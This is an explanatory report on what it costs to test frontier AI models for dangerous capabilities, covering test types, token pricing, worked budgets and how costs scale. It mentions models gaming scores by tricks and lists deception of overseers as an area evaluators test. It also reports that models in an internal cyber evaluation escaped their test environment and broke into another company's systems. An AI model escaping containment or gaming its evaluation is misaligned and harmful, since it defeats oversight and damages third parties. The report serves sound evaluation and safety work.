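# What it costs to test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities

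## What is a dangerous capability assessment, and what has to be paid for?

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests of whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Developers, the companies that train these models, run many of the tests themselves. Outside bodies, public or private, also test the models and are called third-party evaluators. They include government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

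The tests concentrate on a few areas. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research and development. Cyber tests check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Biology and chemistry tests mostly check whether it could give a novice the knowledge or practical skill needed for a weapon. Tests of autonomy and AI research check whether it can complete a long technical project, including building better AI, without human help. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people who oversee it.

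*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. High scores alone therefore do not make a model dangerous. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment well without supplying the centrifuges. A useful test must specify the harm and the kind of person involved, and working those out takes expert time before anyone runs a model.

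Developers use the test results to help decide whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies in which developers set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, and commit to testing whether a model is getting close to them. If it is, the policies prescribe tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and restrictions on its deployment, such as making it refuse certain requests from the public or postponing its release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the decision. A single release can therefore require paying for some tests more than once.

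### How much testing a model gets

Not every model gets every test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three methods, which differ in how directly they bear on real harm.

A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), that may be enough. The tests are mostly automatic and take days.

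A bottleneck assessment tests a model for a particular ability that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm. For example, if novices who want to make a biological weapon usually fail for lack of laboratory skill, the evaluator tests whether the model can supply that skill. For a model close to a threshold, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings are worrying.

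In a threat simulation assessment, evaluators act out a substantial part of the harmful scenario, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts, and measure how far the model gets or how much it helps. The Forum considers this the most realistic method, but says the human studies that the method often relies on are extremely resource intensive, and doubts that running them for every model would be feasible or even informative.

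In principle a developer can stop as soon as a cheaper method gives a reassuring answer, although in practice several kinds of test may run in parallel. The strongest models therefore get the most expensive tests. The cheap option of comparing a new model with an older, safe one also becomes less useful as models improve, because it only helps if the new model is not much better. The Forum warns that near a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards a dangerous ability. Developers may choose to over-test at that point, since missing a capability does more damage than running an unnecessary test.

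### The kinds of test

Within these methods, evaluators use five main kinds of test, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though a long automated test can cost more than a short session with experts.

Question sets are the simplest kind of assessment. The model answers written questions and software grades the answers, sometimes with a second model as the judge. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio, asks the model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows that an easier version of this test hid a real improvement between two models. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which the model must pick out every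 correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

An agentic task is one that the model works on over many steps with tools, such as a command line, instead of answering once. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The usual example in cyber testing is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string. An example for AI research is METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems. Agentic tasks are closer to real work than questions are, but the Forum cautions that capture-the-flag exercises reflect only limited aspects of real cyber threats.

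A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a multi-step attack. An evaluator might give the model control of one office computer and ask it to reach a database several machines away. The evaluator has to pay to build the network and, as with any test of a capable model, to contain the model securely. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

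In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model by hand. A virologist might spend several days asking for help with a dangerous procedure and following up on vague answers, then judge whether a novice could have used the replies. This is slower than automated testing and depends on scarce specialists, but they can pursue complicated scenarios that a fixed set of questions would not cover.

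Uplift trials compare people who have a model's help with people who do not, on a task relevant to harm. CSIS describes two with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did physical laboratory work, and the trial found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing the multi-stage procedure. A written exercise is easier to stage than a laboratory one, but the first trial's result is weak evidence of whether the same people could have produced anything in a laboratory.

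### Three kinds of cost

The bill for all this has one-off, per-model and per-study parts, which behave differently when the next model arrives.

The one-off costs are for building the tasks and measuring how people do on them, which gives a human baseline. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks, which both people and AI agents attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for the current version of its task suite, METR contracts professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. METR uses these times to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It fits a curve that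 predicts success from human task length and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. A time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model itself works.

Building a test suite is not quite a one-off cost, because the suite stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) defines a sufficient evaluation as one whose tasks range from those the model would solve 10% of the time to those it would solve 90% of the time, so a suite needs harder tasks as models improve. METR already warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A suite that tests fewer models before it is replaced costs more per model.

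Per-model costs recur with every release. They cover computing, staff time and elicitation, which is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do. By METR's own account, its staff first set up access to the new model and learn how it behaves. If the model is not yet public, they also have to arrange access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. They then try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Finally, they launch the main test, in which the model makes six independent attempts, or runs, at each task.

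METR's main test consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice, METR has to restart some runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Software and staff then search the records for runs where the model got its score by a trick, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones. Staff also check whether the model's token budget, the most text it may use on one attempt, was large enough. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

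To test a model before its release, an evaluator needs early access to it as well as money. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers commits signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate access to the model, information and time, along with resources such as compute budgets, staffing and engineering support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

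Per-study costs come mainly from uplift trials, which require recruiting participants, forming a control group, supervising the work and, in biology, providing a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically to gauge the risk from the current generation of models as a whole, then applying the result to representative models. These costs are therefore hard to assign to a single model, and the formula below excludes them.

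### The cost of one model

The other two kinds of cost fit into one accounting identity:

cost per model = (tasks × runs per task × average tokens per run × average price per token) + (staff hours × hourly cost) + a share of the one-off costs

A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one, and developers charge by the token for using their models.

| Term | What it means | Usually public? |
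|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Separate problems the model attempts | Often, for the tasks behind a published score |
| Runs per task | Attempts at each problem, several because results vary from one attempt to the next | Sometimes |
| Average tokens per run | Text the model reads and writes in one attempt | Seldom |
| Average price per token | Cost of that text, averaged over reading and writing | List price yes, once the model is on sale; the developer's own cost no |
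| Staff hours | Time spent on set-up, elicitation, repairs and checking | Seldom |
| Hourly cost | Pay and overheads for that time | Seldom |
| Share of one-off costs | Cost of tasks and human baselines, divided by the number of models tested with them | Seldom |

The first bracket is the computing cost. The number of tasks multiplied by the runs per task gives the total number of runs, which UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* treats as the sample size of an evaluation. In an invented example, 100 tasks with six runs each make 600 runs, which use 600 million tokens at an average of one million per run. UK AISI reports that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens.

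Kinds of test differ most in how many tokens they use per run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agentic coding tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, and input tokens, the text the model reads, drove the cost. An agent adds input tokens by repeatedly rereading the record of its earlier steps as it works.

The average price per token hides a detail, because developers usually charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the cost of a single run as

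cost of a run = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

The average price per token is the total cost divided by the total number of tokens. Two models with identical price lists can therefore have different average prices on the same task if one reads more tokens and writes fewer than the other.

It is easy to undercount the runs, because a published score covers only the final test and elicitation uses computing too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, recommends keeping the tasks for tuning prompts and settings separate from those for the reported result. As a rule-of-thumb starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. If an evaluator sets aside 75 of 100 tasks for tuning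 and tries four configurations once on each, that makes 300 runs before the first one that counts towards the score. The cost also includes the tokens used by any second model that grades the answers, and any hardware that a task requires. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes that each RE-Bench problem allows up to eight hours on one to six H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip.

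The rest of the identity is harder to fill in. Bova calculates the cost of an evaluation as the number of tasks times the expected cost per task, a shorter form of the computing bracket. He leaves other measures of cost to future work, including research time, testing time before deployment and staff budgets.

### Which figures are public

Developers usually publish a report, often called a "system card", with each major model. It gives test scores, but NPR found that it can include few details of how the developer reached them. Reed and colleagues compared three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none described its elicitation in full. The standard's checklist includes the number of questions, the number of runs and the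 time allowed for interpreting results, but not tokens, staff hours or money, so a developer could satisfy every item without disclosing what the tests cost.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance for evaluators, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, similarly leaves out cost. It proposes that they share at least the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

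There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. According to UK AISI's summary of the Canadian argument, evaluators should withhold sensitive material, such as weapons-related or cyber test data, because publishing it could help attackers and could let the answers leak into the training of later models. Commercial confidentiality is another reason, and it applies more directly to budgets. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, developers keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, which the EU's AI Office can request. They publish a summary, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information.

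Full accounts of computing costs exist for some general-purpose tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, runs agents through a common set of scaffolds and tracks the cost of each run. For a dangerous capability assessment, outsiders can often estimate a rough range for the computing cost from the published number of runs, a guess at token use and the model's list price. They seldom have comparable information for estimating staff hours or the cost of building the tasks.

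## What does the computing cost for one model?

Computing has more published prices than any other part of testing. The best price data come from cyber tests, where a single run usually costs less than $100. A full test of one model takes hundreds of runs, so it costs thousands of dollars.

### Measured prices per run

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives costs from two evaluators: the institute itself and Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests on AI models. Each ran part of its private set of cyber tasks on models released up to November 2025. The institute limited each run to 50 million tokens. Its runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular limited each run to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Its average cost per run was under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most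 hard tasks, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

A run can cost much less than its budget allows, because it normally ends when the model finds the hidden string. The expensive runs are mostly those where the model keeps failing until it reaches the budget.

Cyber ranges take longer. The best-known one, The Last Ones, was built for UK AISI's tests and simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for each of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and February 2026.

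The same page lists estimates of $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got as far into the network as Opus 4.5 for about half the price, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than older closed models. All four figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the two downloadable models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

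### Why $12,500 per attempt is too high

In April 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) gave a much higher price for a range run, $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for ten. The price was for the ten attempts at The Last Ones described in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had released that model only to selected organisations. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model completed the whole attack in three of the ten.

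Other writers repeated the number, including Blake Crosley, who put it in the title of a blog post and corrected it in October. Crosley (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview and $125 per million output tokens. Breunig's figure applies the output price to all 100 million tokens in the budget, as if the model had written every one.

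In fact the budget covers reading as well as writing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from UK AISI, count input, output and reasoning tokens together towards the limit. (Reasoning tokens are text the model writes while working out what to do.) For an agent, nearly all of that total is input. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent takes 200 steps and that each step adds 500 tokens to the record of its work, half from the model and half from its tools. The model writes 50,000 tokens in total. But it also rereads the record at every step, which adds up to

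500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 10 million tokens

Output is then about 0.5% of the tokens, and pricing everything as output is badly wrong.

Caching lowers the bill further. When an agent resends a long record with a little new text at the end, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for the repeated part. Anthropic normally charges 10% of the input price for text it retrieves from the cache. Storing the text costs 1.25 or 2 times the input price, depending on how long the cache keeps it. Most of an agent's input is repeated text, so most of it can qualify for the low price.

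The table shows the cost of a 100-million-token budget at these prices. The first three rows are calculated from list prices, assuming that the 10% rule also applied to Mythos Preview.

| How the 100 million tokens are priced | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| All as output | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| All as new input | $500 | $2,500 |
| All as input from the cache | $50 | $250 |
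| Price reported by UK AISI, July 2026 | about $85 | none published |

The Opus figure of $85 works out to $0.85 per million tokens, far below the $5 that Anthropic charges for new input, so the model must have read most of the 100 million tokens from the cache. At that average price, at most about 1.4 million of them can have been output.

Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as the two Opus models. If it used the same mix of tokens, a run would have cost about $425, and ten runs about $4,250. Crosley similarly estimates "a few hundred dollars" per run. These figures remain estimates because UK AISI has not published a price for any run that completed the range, and a run that finishes early may use much less than its budget.

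Pricing the whole budget as output would be even more misleading for the models that followed. Mythos 5.1 lists at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but Anthropic charges only $0.25 per million, or 2.5% of the input price, when the model reads from the cache. A budget of 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 if priced entirely as output and $25 if priced entirely as cache reads. The first price is 200 times the second, compared with 50 times for Mythos Preview.

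### A worked example

These prices allow a rough estimate of the computing bill. The example below uses the cyber testing design that McFadyen and colleagues describe, with 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. It assumes each run costs the $10 average. That average comes from older models and a different selection of UK AISI's tasks, so the total is only illustrative.

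| What the evaluator adds | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five runs each | 71 × 5 × $10 | $3,550 |
| Ten attempts at a cyber range | + 10 × $85 | $4,400 |
| A second scaffold, repeating everything | × 2 | $8,800 |
| A model with five times the price per token | × 5 | $44,000 |

The capture-the-flag tasks would cost at most $21,300, assuming each of the 355 runs cost $60, the maximum UK AISI reported.

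Elicitation would add to the total: 300 tuning runs, for example, would cost another $3,000 at $10 each.

The last two lines of the table are the least certain. Doubling the bill for a second scaffold assumes that both use about the same number of tokens, and they may not. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations by the Exgentic project, which found that costs on identical tasks varied by a factor of 33.

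Multiplying by five for a more expensive model has a similar problem, because the number of tokens also depends on the model. A stronger model may solve a task in fewer steps. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks, with three attempts at each. The 117 attempts cost $42.47 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $48.88 with DeepSeek v4 Flash. DeepSeek's model was much cheaper per call, but it made about seven times as many tool calls per attempt. To budget reliably for a new model, an evaluator has to run a small sample of tasks first and measure the cost.

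### Prices of other tests

In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, published prices for tests outside cybersecurity, including agentic tasks, in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Of the four entries useful here, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests general abilities, such as coding and using websites. The other three concern AI research, one of the areas that dangerous capability assessments cover.

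| Test | What the price covers | Price | Model or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs | about $40,000 | Several models, mostly from 2025 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers | about $9,500 | OpenAI's o1, with o3-mini as grader |
| MLE-bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions once | about $5,500 | OpenAI's o1-preview |
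| RE-Bench | One pass through 7 research engineering problems | $140 to $840 | Rented chips only, no tokens |

The $40,000 for the leaderboard covers 81 combinations of a model and a benchmark, which averages about $490 per combination and less than $2 per run. Costs varied widely, though. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, testing one agent cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Agents that cost more to test did not reliably score higher. One cost $2,828 and solved 28.5% of the GAIA tasks, while another cost $1,686 and solved 57.6%.

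The PaperBench price includes a second model that grades the agent's work. The agent's tokens cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, and grading with o3-mini added $66 per paper. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, more than the attempt itself. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid this expense because software can check whether the hidden string is correct.

Most of the dollar figures in this list are out of date. OpenAI released o1 and o1-preview in 2024, and evaluators now test much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models behind the leaderboard's prices, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, three times as much as Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Prices continue to fall within a model family. According to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2 on 10 November 2026 were 20% lower than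 for the version before it. But assessments may not get cheaper as token prices fall, because newer models can also make use of larger token budgets.

### When the model trains other models

The three AI research tests in the list also need GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. In a capture-the-flag task, the model sends commands to an ordinary computer, which costs little to run. In MLE-bench, the agent has to train machine-learning models of its own to do well in the competitions. It gets 24 hours on one GPU for each of the 75 competitions, so one pass through the benchmark takes

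24 hours × 75 competitions = 1,800 GPU-hours

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes a price of $1.50 an hour for that type of chip, which puts the GPU cost at $2,700, about half of the $5,500 total. The o1-preview tokens account for the rest, so the test would still cost $2,700 with a model whose tokens were free.

Under METR's limits on time and chips, a single pass through RE-Bench takes between 56 and 336 H100-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that costs $140 to $840, the range shown in the table. With six runs per problem, the number METR uses in its main time-horizon test, the chips alone would cost $840 to $5,040.

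A token budget cannot limit what an agent spends on GPUs, because the agent can start a training job with one short command and then use few tokens while the GPUs run for hours. Evaluators therefore have to set a separate limit on GPU time for these tests. If that limit is too tight, the model may run out of time to train anything useful, which can hide the ability being tested.

### What repeats cost

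The $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid for one attempt per task with each configuration, which is weak evidence when results vary between attempts. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that eight attempts would bring the total to about $320,000:

$40,000 × 8 = $320,000

Eight times as many runs would raise the cost of one agent's PaperBench result from $9,500 to about $76,000. For the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in the worked example, running each task 40 times instead of five would raise the cost from $3,550 to $28,400. The article treats eight repeats as the standard for a statistically credible result, but that number is a judgement. Cost rises in proportion to the number of runs, while the random error in a measured success rate shrinks only with the square root of that number, so eight times as many runs reduce the error by a factor of about 2.8.

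If a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 22 percentage points with five runs and about 8 points with 40. An average over 71 tasks varies much less than the result for any one task, so five runs per task may be enough to compare two models. But they give a poor estimate of how reliably a model can carry out one specific attack. UK AISI similarly says that the samples in its own experiment were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

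Repeated runs also show whether a model is consistent. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, one agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. A business that wants to use the agent cares about that consistency, but in a dangerous capability assessment a rare success can matter more, since an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

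### Cost per success

Irregular proposes a measure for that case. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, the expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed, which is the same as

cost per success = average cost per run ÷ success rate

In one of Irregular's tasks, the model had to exploit a mistake in how encryption was used. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. In another, it had to move from machine to machine through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount, so a success rate under 5% can still be dangerous.

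Successful runs in the network task cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs, because failed runs often continued to the limit. Counting only the successful runs would therefore greatly understate the cost of the attack.

The measure suits attackers who can retry without consequences. Irregular accepts that the measure is less informative about a state agency attacking a single well-guarded target, where one failed attempt could alert the defenders.

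Rare successes are expensive to find. If the true success rate is 1.7%, five runs have only about an 8% chance of producing even one success, and the evaluator will probably report that the model cannot do the task. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 175 runs, which would cost about $670 at $3.81 each. The network task would take about 71 runs and $2,850. These sums are small for one task but large across a suite of 71 tasks. Irregular wants evaluators to publish the amount they spent on every unsolved task, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is strong evidence of a limit, while failure after $2 is hardly any.

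Cost per success also helps in choosing the token budget. UK AISI and Irregular plotted it against the budget for some of their difficult tasks and found that it falls at first, as longer runs begin to succeed, then rises as more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget is the most economical for an attacker, but it may not show everything a model can do, because the model may solve a few more tasks only with a larger budget.

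In the Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the tasks for $30.43 in total with a limit of $0.80 per attempt. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86.4% for $48.88. The average cost per solved task rose only from $1.03 to $1.45, but the extra four or so tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark, cost about $4.60 each.

The July 2026 paper is one of the few to give costs per solved task for recent models. The table shows four of its results, all with the $2.10 limit. The last column is the third column divided by the number of successful runs, which makes it comparable with Irregular's measure. The paper's own figures are three times as high because it divides the cost of three attempts per task by the equivalent number of tasks solved.

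| Model | Success rate | Cost of all 117 runs | Cost per solved task (paper's figure) | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solved task and by far the worst score. It refused in 106 of the 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117, for a total of $1.64. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate rose to 87.2%, although the researchers caution that other conditions may also have changed between the two tests. A low computing bill can therefore mean that safeguards stopped the test, which is one reason evaluators ask developers for access to versions without them.

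These runs cost far less than UK AISI's, mostly under $1 on average, because the tasks are public competition problems and the researchers stopped every attempt at $2.10. UK AISI reports that on its tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. These figures leave out tasks the models solved only sometimes, so they are closer to the cost of easy successes than to the cost of testing a model at its limit.

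A single result can cost even less. Crosley cites a UK AISI report from April 2026 in which GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering challenge for $1.73. The challenge, which involved working out how a program functions without its source code, had taken an expert about 12 hours. The $1.73 is for one successful session and excludes failed runs, so it cannot serve as a budget for a test.

None of the Cybench prices include the servers that hosted the tasks or the time people spent reviewing the results. Kassianik and colleagues count only the tokens.

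## How does the computing bill change as tasks get longer and models improve?

The price of a run depends on how many tokens the model may use before the evaluator stops it. Older models soon got stuck, so raising this limit increased the cost but did little to improve results. Recent models keep solving more tasks as the limit rises, and evaluators need longer tasks to measure them, so the computing bill can rise even while the price per token falls.

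### What larger budgets revealed

The broadest evidence is the June 2026 paper by McFadyen and colleagues, which covers seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of the models attempted the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity under identical conditions. Each made ten runs per task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. For the two cyber benchmarks, the researchers reused UK AISI's earlier results, from ten models on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones, with five runs per task. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run.

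The researchers kept long runs going in two ways. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, a process called context compaction. The model could also submit more than one answer per run.

| Benchmark | Usual published limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Effect of the larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
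| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | none given | 50 million | still improving at the limit for all 10 models |
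| The Last Ones (cyber range) | none given | 100 million | still improving at the limit for 3 of 5 models |

The gains in points are averages over six models that differed widely. For the two largest gains, the spread across models was almost as big as the gain itself. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

Larger token budgets do not always raise scores much. On SWE-Bench Pro, an extra 14 million tokens per run raised the score by only a third of a point. Those tokens would cost up to $12 more per run at $0.85 per million, the average price UK AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on its range. On the cyber tasks, however, even 50 million tokens were too few to show where the models' scores would level off.

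Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the progress came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently, rather than from using fewer tokens. An evaluator who uses a small fixed token budget will therefore underestimate new models more than old ones, and one who keeps last year's budget to save money will also underestimate how fast models are improving.

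Published scores rarely come with enough information to correct for this. The researchers checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including developers' system cards, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

Several short runs can't reliably replace one long run. When the researchers divided the same total budget among ten runs, the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On the three benchmarks where the model works with tools, it rose by only 3 to 6 points. For some of the newest models, ten short runs did worse than one long run.

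*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that, after the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than they would have by making independent attempts and keeping the best. With 100 million tokens in total on one packing puzzle, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. The best way to divide a budget therefore varies by task, and finding it takes extra runs.

### How the budget changes the measured time horizon

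In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* added results on time horizons. Models solved about 8% of the institute's capture-the-flag tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million.

The institute used an 80% time horizon instead of the usual 50%. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the strongest models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14.

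The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. UK AISI had earlier estimated, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the 4.7 months also held for those models at the small budget, horizons would be doubling about every 2.9 months at the large one:

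4.7 months ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months

For 71 tasks with five runs each, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per run increases the maximum total from about 0.9 billion to 17.75 billion tokens. At $0.85 per million tokens, the maximum cost rises from about $750 to about $15,100.

The evaluator does not have to pay for separate runs at both budgets, because it can get the small-budget result from the long runs by counting only the successes that came before 2.5 million tokens. This assumes that the model works the same way whatever its budget, but in a July 2026 post on measures of model ability, METR (2026) points out that an agent may choose a different strategy if it expects to work for a day instead of a week.

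A higher token limit also makes a test suite too easy sooner. According to a UK AISI post quoted by METR, without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. An evaluator who raises the limit may soon have to pay for harder tasks as well.

### Why each further gain costs more

On its cyber tasks, UK AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

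success rate = a + b × log₂(token budget)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds *b* percentage points. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but costs 50 times as much.

UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings in tokens. At that rate, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 650 million tokens. At $0.85 per million tokens, the maximum price of a run would rise from about $43 to about $560.

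Since successful runs stop early, the average cost would rise a little less than the maximum. On the same line, the average run would use about 39 million tokens under the 50-million limit and about 380 million under the larger limit, roughly ten times as many for a success rate 20 points higher. The line must flatten eventually because success rates can't exceed 100%, but nobody has yet found where it does on these tasks.

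Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs to solve any one task varies within a fairly narrow range. Different tasks need very different amounts, so each increase in the token budget lets the model solve a few more. The score on a whole benchmark can therefore rise smoothly with the budget even if individual tasks don't improve smoothly.

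For a particular dangerous task, a budget well below that range will probably show nothing, even if the model can do the task. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the length of runs, although they also propose ways of predicting some expensive results from cheaper ones. Their full evaluation had five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run:

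5 × 107 × 50 million ≈ 27 billion tokens

That is the maximum for one model.

### How many tokens a 40-hour task needs

To budget for longer tasks, an evaluator needs to know how token use grows with the time a task takes a person. UK AISI compared the two for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task it took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship is a power law, which can be written as

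tokens needed = c × (human hours)^k

where *c* is the number of tokens for a one-hour task. If *k* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *k* is more than 1, tokens grow faster than human time.

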